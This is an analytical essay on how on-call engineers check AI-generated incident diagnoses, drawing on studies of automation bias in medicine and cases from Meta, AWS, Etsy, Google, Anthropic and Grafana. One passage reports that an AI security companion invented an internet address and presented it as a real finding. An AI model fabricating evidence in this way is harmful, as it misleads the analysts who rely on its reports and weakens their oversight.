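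Huawei's operators seem to have had a similar preference. *Log-Insight* (Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that condenses millions of log lines into a short file of statistical clues, which a language model turns into a ranked list of possible causes. One clue might be that one version of an app accounts for 26.5% of the errors and none of the successes. In tests on 11 past incidents, the right cause was among the top three in more than 90% of runs. Operators consistently named the section listing the clues and log patterns as a key reason for adopting the system. This comes from the developers' own summary of feedback, which doesn't include a count of how many operators looked anything up.

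Engineers may use a ranked list of possible causes differently from a single diagnosis, because they have to choose among the entries. But if an engineer only ever tries the first entry, the list works much like a single diagnosis.

### Do incidents end sooner?

Companies that deploy these agents tend to judge them by resolution time, which can reveal little, as the runbook agent at Amazon Web Services shows. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* covers 232 tickets that eight engineers, taking turns on call, handled over 17 weeks. The agent searched the team's runbooks and telemetry and posted its first comment after a median of 36 seconds.

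The paper's weekly figures don't support its claims that MTTR trended downward and that the team resolved incidents faster. For tickets that monitoring software opened, MTTR was 2.7 days in the first week, 12.9 in the third and 0.7 in the eighth. In the second phase of the study, it was under a day in one week and 8.8 days in the next. The average over all such tickets rose slightly, from about 4.2 days in the first phase to about 4.7 in the second. The agent worked on every incident, so the study had no tickets handled without it for comparison.

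Even a real benefit would be hard to see in these numbers. If the agent saved half an hour of diagnosis on a ticket that stayed open for 4.2 days, MTTR would fall by about 0.5%. The paper acknowledges that time to diagnosis would have been a better measure, but the ticketing system didn't record it.

When a faulty internal library caused an incident that no runbook covered, the agent suggested a loosely related runbook that didn't help, and the on-call engineer solved the problem by intuition. The engineer set the suggestion aside, but obviously irrelevant advice is the easiest kind to reject. The paper also reports that different engineers tended to converge on similar approaches when given the same suggestions, and it counts this as a gain in consistency. That is a benefit when the suggestions are good, but if a suggestion were wrong, convergence would mean that several engineers make the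 same mistake.

Meta's *DrP* (2025) describes a platform that runs programmed investigations. It reports much larger figures, with 50,000 analyses a day for over 300 teams and a 20 to 80% reduction in MTTR, but these are no easier to interpret. The wide range in MTTR reduction could reflect very different teams, incidents or ways of measuring. The number of analyses shows that the software runs often, but doesn't show whether anyone reads the results.

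Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes an earlier, much weaker system. It first used rules, such as who owns the code, to narrow thousands of recent code changes to a few hundred. A small language model, Llama 2, then compared those in batches of up to 20 until five were left. On past investigations, using only the information available at the start, the five included the true cause 42% of the time. An engineer would still have to find the right change among the five, although people sometimes quote the result as 42% accuracy. Assuming one cause per investigation, about one in twelve of the listed changes was the true cause.

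The ZenML summary of the later Meta talk uses a stricter measure of accuracy and reports that the agent's first hypothesis is right just over 40% of the time. It also reports that the time from detecting an incident to containing it fell by more than 60% across over 1,000 incidents. If both figures describe the same incidents, Meta's engineers saw about 600 wrong first hypotheses. Data on how they handled those would be better evidence about overreliance than any study in this section. The summary gives only the speaker's view that wrong hypotheses help by ruling things out, which they do only if an engineer finds out they are wrong.

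### What ratings and usage counts leave unknown about checking

Meta warned in a 2024 post that its system could suggest wrong causes and mislead engineers. To reduce this risk, the system withholds low-confidence answers, and responders can check its results by reproducing them independently. Meta gives no figures on how many responders did so, or on what happened when they didn't.

An engineer in the Microsoft study raised a related worry that on-call engineers might take longer to investigate after an incorrect suggestion. About 70% of the scores for the models' overall usefulness were 3 or more out of 5 (the published counts add up to 27 scores, although 25 engineers took part), but these scores don't measure whether incorrect suggestions slow investigations. An engineer can give a 4 to a suggestion that would have saved her an hour, or to one that is merely well written and close to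 the truth. In either case, she knew the answer before she saw the suggestion, so she didn't have to decide whether to test it.

Usage records don't show whether an analyst checked a draft before filing it. Suppose two security analysts each file the companion's draft unchanged after eight minutes. One spent four of those minutes searching the logs to confirm that the computer had contacted the suspicious address. The other answered email until the draft was finished, then pasted it in. Both tickets would show complete reuse, an unchanged verdict and the same time to close. If the draft was right, the outcome would also be the same.

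The security records contain a few signs of checking. Analysts sent the companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, and asked for raw evidence on six. In one of these exchanges, an analyst asked where an internet address had come from and discovered that the companion had invented it. The companion had listed the address as a suspicious sign, and it looked just like a real finding. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but it shows only that one analyst did on one ticket.

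A better sign of checking is that analysts added their own screenshots on 51 tickets, so they must have opened at least one source themselves on each. The researchers report this count but don't discuss it as evidence of checking. Some analysts were probably filling gaps, since on 12 tickets they supplied details by hand that the companion's tools had failed to find. Others may have been testing what the companion had written. On the remaining 57 tickets, analysts could have looked up the same sources without saving a screenshot, so the number of tickets on which they checked the companion's work could be higher or lower than 51.

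Companies may already have the missing information about how on-call engineers check AI diagnoses. Tools for searching logs and metrics often record who ran which query and when. A company could compare those records with the times of the AI's diagnosis and the engineer's first action to see what she looked at in between. None of the studies here did this. The method would still miss checks made by asking a colleague, and it couldn't distinguish a search that tests the diagnosis from one that only looks for support for it.

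## How engineers check a diagnosis, and what checking costs

There is better evidence on how on-call engineers test their own ideas about an incident's cause without AI than on how they check an AI's diagnosis. They will probably use the same habits to check an AI's diagnosis.

### How engineers diagnose an outage without AI

Allspaw's Lund University master's thesis, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (2015), reconstructs a single outage at the online marketplace Etsy from chat transcripts, records of which graphs the engineers opened, the times of code changes, and interviews. A 2020 summary of the thesis, with the same title, gives the sequence of events.

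On 4 December 2014, during the holiday shopping season, Etsy's personalised homepage fell back to a generic list of trending items. Reports came in at 1:06 p.m., and eight engineers investigated. At 1:18 they noticed that the request that fills the homepage's sidebar had become much slower. By 1:32 they had traced the errors to requests for data about one closed shop. They suspected the sidebar's "featured shop" module until 1:36, when they discovered that a post on Etsy's blog linked to the shop. The team then brought in someone who worked on the blog, unpublished the post, and had the sidebar running again by 2:15 with its blog module switched off. The site normally stores shop data for reuse, but it didn't store the error it got for a closed shop, so every page load sent a new request.

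The engineers voiced five hypotheses, and after each one they searched for data that would confirm or refute it. Allspaw identifies three rules of thumb for deciding where to look. They started with recent software changes that coincided with the trouble. When no change fit, they widened the search to anything they could think of. Among these possibilities, they chose whichever came to mind most easily because the symptoms resembled a difficult past incident or any recent one. A fourth rule was to rely more on review by colleagues than on automated tests when changing the software. Twice they pushed a change without waiting for the tests to finish.

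The rule about recent changes affects how engineers judge an AI diagnosis. In the checkout incident, an experienced engineer without AI would also have suspected the release that began at 02:31. If an AI report names that release, she may take the match with her own first guess as confirmation. At Etsy, the trigger was a closed shop and a blog post, which a list of software releases normally wouldn't include.

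The Etsy team worked mostly on limiting the damage rather than restoring everything at once. In *Debugging Incidents in Google's Distributed Systems*, Chan and Cooper (2020) report the same priority, based on a study of 20 incidents and interviews with the first responders. On-call engineers always tried to contain a problem before looking for its root cause. They all started with metrics, such as error rates and delays, and surveyed the whole system to find the broken part, typically opening logs only afterward.

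An AI report changes this order, because the engineer sees log lines about one suspected cause before she has surveyed anything. A survey might have led her to the database in the checkout incident. So an engineer who starts from the report may still need to do a quick survey, even when nothing in the report looks wrong.

### What each check can and cannot catch

Opening a cited log line takes seconds. It lets an engineer spot evidence that the AI made up or misread, such as the internet address that the security analysts' companion invented, and real lines taken from the wrong machine or hour. It can't show that the line is related to the cause, so the checkout report would pass this check.

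Rerunning the AI's query catches a result that the AI summarised badly or that has since changed. But the same query usually returns the same result, with the same gaps. If the AI searched only the checkout service's logs, the rerun will too. Changing one thing, such as the time range or the service, is more useful. For example, a graph of memory use over the past week would show whether memory also climbs on nights without a release. Even a changed query can't find something the system never recorded.

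Comparing times can rule out a cause, since a change made after the symptoms began didn't start them, but it is much weaker evidence that something was the cause. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter from its handbook for SREs, treats correlations between graphs as suggestions about where a problem might have begun. The shape of a graph provides a little more evidence. An engineer in Chan and Cooper's study asked whether errors had jumped and stayed high, jumped and fallen back, or risen steadily, since a steady rise may point to a gradual rollout. That inference would have been misleading in the checkout incident, where memory climbed steadily from 02:35. The climb fits a release spreading from copy to copy, but it also fits requests piling up behind a reporting job that began at 02:30.

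The engineer can also look for what she would expect to see if the diagnosis were false. This was the check that worked in the checkout incident, where copies on the old version were crashing too. It takes more knowledge than the other checks, since she has to know where to see which version each copy runs. If the release had already reached every copy, she couldn't have compared the two versions. Looking in one place and finding nothing only weakly supports the diagnosis, and if she does disprove it, she still has to find the cause.

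Finally, she can try a reversible action, as the Etsy team did when it unpublished the blog post. This tests the diagnosis and may also end the outage. But an action often does several things at once. Rolling back the checkout release also restarts every copy of the service, so the errors would stop for a while whether or not the release caused them. A better test would be to roll back a few copies, restart a few others on the new release, and compare the two groups. If both recovered and then failed again in the same way, the release would be an unlikely cause.

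Engineers can misjudge which actions are safe to try. Chan and Cooper describe an engineer at Google who suspected that a service was running out of capacity and tried to add some through a configuration change. He misunderstood the tool, and the change removed a server in one location, which raised the error rate in the others. Because he considered the change safe, he didn't watch it closely and at first missed the signs of lost capacity. A second engineer, investigating the original problem, had to dig through logs before he or she connected the new errors to the change and rolled it back.

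### When a check is worth its time

While engineers check a diagnosis, customers may still be seeing errors. *Dear researchers* (2026), an engineer's account of what makes incident response hard, lists this pressure first, along with the fact that a failure keeps changing while people work on it. Engineers therefore can't check everything, and a simple calculation helps show which checks are worth the time.

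Six quantities matter:

- p, the chance that the diagnosis is wrong
- d, the chance that the check detects this if it is wrong
- L, the minutes lost by acting on a wrong diagnosis
- c, the minutes the check takes
- f, the chance that the check leads the engineer to reject a diagnosis that was right
- M, the minutes that such a mistaken rejection costs.

A check saves L minutes when the diagnosis is wrong and the check detects it, which happens with probability p·d. It always costs c minutes, and it costs another M when the engineer throws out a right diagnosis. On average, then, checking pays when

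p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

The numbers below are invented. They assume d = 0.8, f = 0.05 and M = 20 throughout.

| Situation | p | L | c | Minutes saved | Minutes spent | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong one time in four | 0.25 | 40 | 5 | 8 | 5.75 | yes |
| AI wrong one time in ten | 0.10 | 40 | 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 | no |
| Same AI, half-minute check | 0.10 | 40 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 | yes |
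| Same AI, destructive fix | 0.10 | 600 | 5 | 48 | 5.9 | yes |

Rearranging the inequality shows that a check is worthwhile when the error rate p is above (c + f·M) / (d·L + f·M). With L = 40, this threshold is 6/33, or about 18%, for the five-minute check and about 4.5% for the half-minute check. So if a team wants its engineers to keep checking a fairly accurate agent, making checks quicker will work better than telling people to be careful. That may be part of why Huawei's operators valued the list of clues in Log-Insight's reports.

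The last row of the table covers a fix that destroys data. Suppose the AI blames a full disk and recommends deleting a storage volume. The engineer can't undo the deletion, and restoring the data from a backup takes ten hours. L is then 600 minutes, and the five-minute check is worth doing as long as the AI is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. If no backup exists, the loss can't be measured in minutes, and she should check however good the AI's record is. If she can undo an action in two minutes, L is small, so it can make sense to try the action first and check while it runs.

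A severe outage is not in itself a reason to skip the check. If each minute of downtime costs ten times as much, both sides of the inequality grow tenfold and the answer stays the same. The answer changes only if the cost per minute changes during the incident. An engineer who can quickly contain the damage, for example by sending traffic elsewhere, lowers the cost of every later minute, including those she spends checking. This is a good argument for containing the damage before checking the diagnosis, the order that engineers at Etsy and Google already followed.

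Engineers rarely know p, the chance that a diagnosis is wrong, and they can't get it from the confidence label on an ARGUS report. Meta's agent, whose first hypothesis was reportedly right just over 40% of the time, would have a p of nearly 0.6. With the other numbers unchanged, a five-minute check would save about 19 minutes for 5.4 minutes spent. A check would save much less time for a team whose agent had been right 95 times in 100, but the team could know its agent was that accurate only if someone had recorded the true cause each time.

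The calculation also shows when to stop. Start with p = 0.25 and suppose that the diagnosis passes the five-minute check. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is wrong falls to

0.25 × 0.2 / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%

which is below the 18% threshold, so a second check of the same kind wouldn't be worth making. Now suppose that the engineer only opens a cited log line, and that this would expose one wrong diagnosis in ten. After a pass, the chance that the diagnosis is wrong is still about 23%. She has looked at real evidence and may well feel reassured, but she has hardly any more reason to believe the diagnosis than before.

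### People can look at the evidence and miss the error

A detection rate of 80% may be too high. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) reports an experiment with 120 medical students that measured a quantity close to a detection rate. The students prescribed medicines for invented patients on a simulated system, and one medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the software gave no alerts, and in others it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. The system included a drug reference, and the researchers had told the students that alerts could be wrong and that the reference took priority.

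Without alerts, students opened the reference page for the dangerous medicine 47.1% of the time. When the alert software was on but had missed the danger, they opened it 15.4% of the time. When the software raised a false alert about a safe medicine, they opened that medicine's page 48.9% of the time. But 45.9% of those who opened it still followed the alert, although the page contradicted it. Lyell and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

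If on-call engineers were like these students, d would be about 0.54. At p = 0.25, the five-minute check would then save 5.4 minutes but take 5.75, so it would no longer save time overall. The figure shouldn't be applied directly to practising engineers, because they know more about their systems than the students knew about drugs and, unlike the students, they have a time limit when on call. The students who opened the page may also have been more careful to begin with, so some of their success may not be due to the page.

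The gap between 15.4% and 48.9% may matter more for incidents than the exact value of d. It suggests that people check what the software mentions and neglect what it leaves out, such as the database in the checkout incident.

How hard a diagnosis is to check probably matters too. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 papers on experiments in which people could have verified the automation's output and done the task themselves. It found automation bias even when people had only one task, although researchers had generally believed it occurred only when people juggled several. The single tasks where it occurred typically involved diagnosis and had high verification complexity, meaning that checking the automation's output took a lot of mental work. Diagnosing an incident fits that description well, since the evidence is spread over many services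 and nobody understands all of them.

The review is less conclusive than this suggests. The 40 studies measured automation bias in very different ways, and few reported whether it was statistically significant against a control group. The prescribing experiment, which Lyell and Coiera helped to run, is also evidence against a simple link. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the original report of that experiment, found that neither harder tasks nor interruptions led to more automation-bias errors. Students spent 19.5% of their time on the reference in the harder scenarios, which had eight medicines, and 33.6% in the easier ones, which had three. So complexity seems to have reduced checking without visibly increasing mistakes. Lyell and colleagues suggest that even the easy scenarios may have been complex enough to cause the errors.

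### Two things that checking missed in ARGUS

Most of the five checks would have passed the agent's diagnosis in the deleted-image case from the *ARGUS* interviews. The agent was right that the system couldn't fetch the image, so an engineer who opened the cited evidence or reran the query would have seen the same error. Checking recent changes in the cluster would have shown nothing, because the clean-up policy that deleted the image ran at the cloud provider. Uploading the image again would have fixed the job, though perhaps only until the policy next ran.

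To find the policy, someone had to ask why the image was missing and then look outside the systems the agent could reach. Senja and colleagues report that every failure their participants mentioned came from a limit on the agent's access rather than from bad reasoning. ARGUS lists the queries that failed, but not the systems it cannot query. Each report could easily end with a line naming those systems, so that an engineer with only a few minutes would know where her own check can find something new. The researchers propose something similar for future versions.

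The other case concerns the people doing the checking. Two raters independently scored ten ARGUS reports for correctness, evidence and usable fixes, which made 30 scores. They agreed on 25. A practising on-call engineer at the partner company then settled the five disagreements, and also lowered four scores where both raters had given full marks. (That is the number in the paper's text. Its table marks five.)

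The changes show what the engineer noticed. The raters had scored two reports against written criteria and found them sound, but both had problems. One recommended inspecting the connection to Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, although nothing in the evidence pointed to Vault. The other identified the program that kept crashing but missed that it depended on a separate settings file, and its fix did not include checking that file.

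A second engineer might have changed different scores, but this one found fault with at least four of the 25 scores on which two careful readers, working without the pressure of an outage, had agreed. In the calculation above, d therefore depends on who is checking as well as on what they check. A reader without operational experience can check a report thoroughly and still approve a fix that an experienced responder wouldn't use. Senja and colleagues add that engineers verify each command before running it. That would catch some of these problems, but the researchers didn't observe anyone doing it.

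### What developers do instead of checking

When a full check takes too much effort, people look for an easier one. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. Supervising coding agents differs from incident response, since a developer reviewing code usually has no outage to end. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. But the paper describes shortcuts that on-call engineers could easily take too.

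Some developers judged an agent's work by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the agent's output and explanation, looking for anything odd. An on-call engineer would be taking a similar shortcut if she accepted a diagnosis because the agent's account of its investigation sounded sensible, or because the error rate had dropped. One developer, however, read and approved every line when the code belonged to a larger system, because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked.

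Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to tools that produce more than anyone can read. The cost calculation partly supports this view, because a quick check that catches some errors can be more useful than a thorough one that nobody has time to do. Rejecting an agent's answer also creates more work. The developers said that each time they asked for a correction, they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. An engineer who asks the agent for another diagnosis likewise has to check the new one, and so incurs c twice.

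One developer gives the same prompt to two different agents and has more confidence in the answer if they agree. This check is less reliable if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each is wrong a quarter of the time, that their errors are independent, and that two wrong agents name the same wrong cause one time in five. When they agree, they are wrong only about 2% of the time. But if both read the checkout service's telemetry and neither can see the database, both may wrongly name the release as the cause every time an incident like this occurs, and their agreement would then add no evidence beyond a single agent's answer.

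The Etsy team also relied on agreement, deciding on changes mainly by consensus. But its members could bring in someone with different knowledge, such as the colleague they invited who worked on the blog. Two agents with the same access are more like the two ARGUS raters, who could agree and both miss what the on-call engineer saw.

Developers also deferred to agents in areas they didn't know. One said he usually has to trust the model when it uses a library he has never worked with. Another had released a feature in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line of the code and said it "looked legit", though he added, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

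This kind of deference is hard to fault on time alone. At p = 0.25, a newcomer who needs 15 minutes for a check and catches only half the errors would spend almost 16 minutes to save an average of five. If the fix is easy to reverse, she is better off trying it and watching what happens. If it isn't, she can wake a colleague who knows the system and could do the same check in five minutes. She should describe the symptoms before she mentions the AI's conclusion, to avoid anchoring him.

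## Following wrong diagnoses and ignoring right ones

A search of the research literature found no controlled experiment that gave on-call engineers wrong AI diagnoses and counted how many they accepted. One may still exist, because engineers often present their work on incidents at conferences without publishing a paper. The same gap exists in a neighbouring field, where *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) studies a language model that explains autonomous software agents' behaviour to a human operator. Much of the paper depends on the assumption that a well-written but wrong explanation misleads the operator. The paper acknowledges that it didn't test this, and suggests that even a study asking about ten people to pick out the corrupted explanations would help.

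Published records of live deployments don't fill the gap. The runbook agent at Amazon Web Services also proposed edits to the team's runbooks after each incident. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* describes one wrong edit, which told engineers to check a log file that didn't exist for that service. A reviewer caught it. The paper reports that engineers accepted most suggestions, but it gives no count and doesn't establish how many of those were right. This mistake was also easier to catch than a wrong diagnosis during an outage, because the reviewer didn't have to restore service at the same time and could check the edit by looking for the file.

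The closest controlled evidence comes from two medical experiments, one with nurses and one with pathologists.

### Nurses with misleading predictions

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, describe an experiment they published in *npj Digital Medicine*. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. They did well if they rated the emergencies high and the other patients low.

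According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), everyone saw a chart of the patient's details, vital signs and lab results. The AI help on top of that came in four versions:

- none
- a prediction, given as the percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care
- annotations on the chart, highlighting the data relevant to the patient's condition
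- both the prediction and the annotations.

When the predictions were most correct, participants did 53–67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96–120% worse.

The article doesn't define the scale, so it's unclear how the score could fall by more than 100%. The score may reflect the difference between participants' ratings for emergencies and for other patients. A fall of 100% would then eliminate the difference, and a larger fall would mean that participants worried more about the stable patients than about those in danger. This fits the researchers' statement that participants with misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

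Participants without AI had handled these same cases easily, so the people who followed the AI to a wrong answer would probably have been right on their own. Morey and colleagues write that participants didn't reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. They also argue that the cause wasn't a lack of effort or a decision to leave the judgement to the AI, though the article doesn't present the analyses behind this.

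Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told Ohio State University that it "swept everything else away". Annotations alone helped less than predictions did when the AI was right, and did less harm when it was wrong.

J. Paul Reed manages incident operations at the financial company Chime. In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk about AI in incidents, he interprets the study's chart as showing that people did best with the annotations alone. He concludes that AI is more useful for gathering data and directing attention than for supplying a conclusion. Leaving out the conclusion is reasonable for an agent that is often wrong, but for an accurate agent it would give up some of the benefit, because engineers would also be less influenced by correct diagnoses.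 Evidence can also steer an engineer without a stated conclusion. In the checkout incident, a report that showed only the memory graph and the entry for the 02:31 release would still have pointed the engineer to the release.

### How often the AI has to be right

The nurse results suggest a simple question: how accurate must an AI be before its help outweighs its harm? If people gain G when it is right and lose H when it is wrong, and it is right a share q of the time, the two balance when

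q·G = (1 − q)·H, so q = H / (G + H)

With the figures from the experiment, the break-even accuracy is:

| | 53% better when right | 67% better when right |
|---|---|---|
| **96% worse when wrong** | 64% | 59% |
| **120% worse when wrong** | 69% | 64% |

On these numbers, an AI would do more harm than good if it were right in fewer than about 59% of cases, and would be a net benefit above 69%. This is only an illustration, because it treats every prediction as either the best or the worst in the experiment, and most predictions from a real system would fall somewhere between.

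There are also good reasons not to apply the nurses' range to incidents. It is based on ratings of concern rather than minutes of downtime, and what an engineer gains or loses depends mostly on the fix. If a right diagnosis saves her 20 minutes and acting on a wrong one loses her 40, the AI has to be right 67% of the time (40/60), which falls inside the nurses' range by coincidence. If she can undo the mistake in five minutes, 20% is enough. If the wrong fix destroys data that takes ten hours to restore, the AI has to be right about 97% of the time.

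These figures are for an engineer who follows every diagnosis without checking it, and engineers at Meta probably don't. Their agent's reported accuracy is just over 40%. If a right diagnosis saved them 20 minutes and a wrong one lost them 40, they would lose about 16 minutes per incident on average by following every diagnosis. Yet Meta reportedly contained incidents faster than before. If the agent was the reason, the engineers must have rejected many of the wrong diagnoses, or lost much less time on each than they gained from a right one.

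An engineer can query the system, whereas the nurses could only look at a chart and choose a number, so she should be better at catching mistakes. But rejecting an AI's answer takes her more effort, because she then has to find the cause herself, while a nurse who disagreed with the prediction simply gave a different rating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. It is unclear whether being able to query the system matters more than the extra effort, so engineers could do better or worse than the nurses.

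The participants were also mostly undergraduates, and an experienced responder knows her own services better than a student knows intensive care.

Even a correct break-even figure could hide a serious problem. Suppose an agent saves 20 minutes in each of nine incidents and adds 170 minutes to the tenth. It saves an average of one minute per incident, but the company has nine slightly shorter outages and one much longer one. Morey and colleagues make a similar argument against judging these systems by average performance, and recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly.

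### Pathologists who gave up right answers

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested working specialists. Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real image model, so its mistakes were realistic. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

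One kind of DNA test requires a tumour-cell share of at least 25%, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, a participant switched from the other side of 25% to the AI's side. The AI was right in 29 of those cases and wrong in 38. The paper reports the 38 cases, 7% of all aided estimates, as its rate of automation bias.

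The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant was wrong to begin with and so had no right answer to give up. An overreliance rate would count only the occasions when the participant had been right and the AI was wrong. If there were 100 such occasions, giving way on 38 of them would be a rate of 38%. The paper's main results don't include the actual number, so the 7% doesn't show that overreliance was much milder here than in the nurse results.

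The AI improved the estimates on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. This can happen even though more than half of the switches went the wrong way, because the verdict switches only when an estimate crosses 25%, regardless of how far the estimate moves.

The AI may not have caused all of the 38. Tumour-cell percentages are hard to judge by eye, and nobody repeated the task without AI for comparison. A pathologist who answered 27% the first time might have answered 23% two weeks later even without the AI.

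The experiment also measured anchoring. A statistical model of the final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to the participant's own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. For example, if a pathologist first estimated 20% and the AI estimated 40%, the final estimate would be about 29% (ignoring the model's constant term), which is on the other side of the line from the pathologist's first estimate. The AI's estimate had less influence when it was worse than the participant's own, but it still had some.

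Anchoring would work differently in an incident, because an engineer can't choose a cause halfway between a faulty release and a reporting job. It would affect which telemetry she opens first and how long she keeps looking for proof that the release is to blame. The pathology experiment doesn't measure either of these effects.

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. The researchers scored reliance from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it). The score fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, or 0.18 from the least experienced to the most. Only two participants had less than five years of experience, so the result for the least experienced is uncertain. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less, while those who felt more confident with the AI's help relied on it more.

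The score doesn't separate right advice from wrong, so the experienced pathologists may also have ignored more of the good advice, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. Morey and colleagues write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Both findings can be true, because an expert can discount everything an AI suggests without being better at telling which suggestions are wrong.

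### Does time pressure make it worse?

On-call engineers usually work under time pressure. The pathology experiment only partly supports the idea that such pressure makes people follow an AI more. Participants gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it.

Those 19 answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure seems to make automation bias more severe. But with so few cases and such varied errors, the standard error is about 6 points, so the 8-point difference could easily be due to chance.

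The reliance score is better evidence because it uses nearly all the estimates. It rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, and chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 2% of the time. The rise may partly reflect more erratic answers, because the score measures how far a participant moved but not in which direction. Someone who starts at 20%, sees the AI's 40% and answers 10% still scores 0.25.

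Earlier findings conflict on how time pressure affects reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people relied on automation more under time pressure, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that they relied on it less. Findings on anchoring also conflict. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that people stayed closer to an AI's predictions of student performance when they had less time, but Zong and Guo (2022) found that time pressure did not affect anchoring when shoppers judged prices.

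The format of the advice could explain some of the disagreement. A pathologist can read a single number faster than she can count cells, but an ARGUS report takes longer to read, especially under stress. A hurried engineer might read only the line naming the cause and act on it, or she might skip the report because her own routine is faster, and so miss a correct diagnosis. A ten-second countdown is also very different from an hour-long outage that wakes the engineer up and has customers complaining throughout.

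### A lost cache that looked like too much traffic

A few first-hand accounts cover real incidents. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, helps keep Claude running and uses Claude to investigate its own outages. His talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, published in August 2026, describes a mistake that Claude has made repeatedly.

While Claude writes an answer, its servers keep a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text they have already processed. If the servers lose that cache, they have to process many prompts again from the beginning. On the monitoring graph, requests roughly double just as errors appear, and later both fall together. Each time Palcuie asked Claude to explain such a graph, Claude answered that request volume had increased and the service needed more servers. The real problem was the lost cache, which had created the extra work.

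Palcuie caught the mistake because he had seen the same outage many times in the past year, and he doesn't describe running a test. He says he has corrected Claude on this six or seven times. He says that writing the pattern into Claude's standing instructions fixes this error, but that Claude will still confuse correlation with causation in other situations.

Engineers can most easily reject a wrong diagnosis when they recognise the fault, but this doesn't help with faults they haven't met before. Palcuie expects that a new member of the team would accept the capacity explanation immediately, though he doesn't report a case of this happening. His prediction is plausible because the extra processing was real, and more servers would have absorbed some of it. Adding them might well have eased the errors for a while, which would have seemed to confirm the wrong diagnosis, much as the rollback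 did in the checkout incident. A newcomer could probably have caught the mistake by checking whether users were sending more requests than usual or the servers were only doing more work for each one.

The talk also includes incidents where Claude was right. On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked it to look into a rise in server errors. He would have treated them as an ordinary bug and passed them to the team that owned the code. Claude found that about 200 accounts were sending requests with exactly 22 images each. These accounts were part of a batch of about 4,000 created at around the same time, and Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he wouldn't have paged the team that deals with account abuse without this finding, so it probably prevented an omission error.

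In another incident, Palcuie was reading logs by hand while a colleague, two or three months into the job, had Claude search them. Claude found the failing line of code before Palcuie had finished two pages. He thinks newer colleagues can be faster because they don't feel they have to look through everything themselves. If he is right about both incidents, inexperience can help or hurt an engineer, depending on whether the AI is right.

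His account of Claude's errors is fairly credible, since he works for the company that sells it and so has little reason to exaggerate them. But he chose the incidents himself and doesn't say how often Claude was right. The incidents show that engineers do reject wrong diagnoses, but not how often.

Accepting a wrong diagnosis can also cause trouble after the incident. Palcuie warns against sharing AI-written incident reviews that nobody has checked, because Claude is quick to name a single root cause and later summaries may draw on the mistake. The Amazon paper similarly recommends preventing an agent from reading its own earlier feedback. ARGUS draws on past incidents and counts them towards its confidence label. If the record of the checkout incident wrongly blamed the release, it could help produce the same diagnosis, with a higher label, the next time the reporting job took all the connections.

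### A right diagnosis 20 minutes early

Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) describes an incident in late 2025 in which an AI diagnostic agent found the right cause well before the engineers. After an alert that Grafana's AI assistant had become slow, on-call engineers searched dashboards and logs, reverted recent releases and restarted the affected clusters. Meanwhile, an experimental version of the company's diagnostic agent investigated in the background. After eight minutes, it traced the slowdown to a new feature for analysing usage, whose database query had taken up all the available connections. The engineers reached the same conclusion after 28 minutes.

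It's unclear why the engineers needed the other 20 minutes, because Grafana Labs doesn't say whether anyone read the agent's result during the incident. The post includes a chat message linking to the investigation, but not the time it was sent. The engineers may not have known the result was there, which a notification would fix. Someone may have read it and doubted it, which would make the delay an example of underreliance. Or the engineers may already have been checking the right cause when the result arrived, so reading it would have saved them little time.

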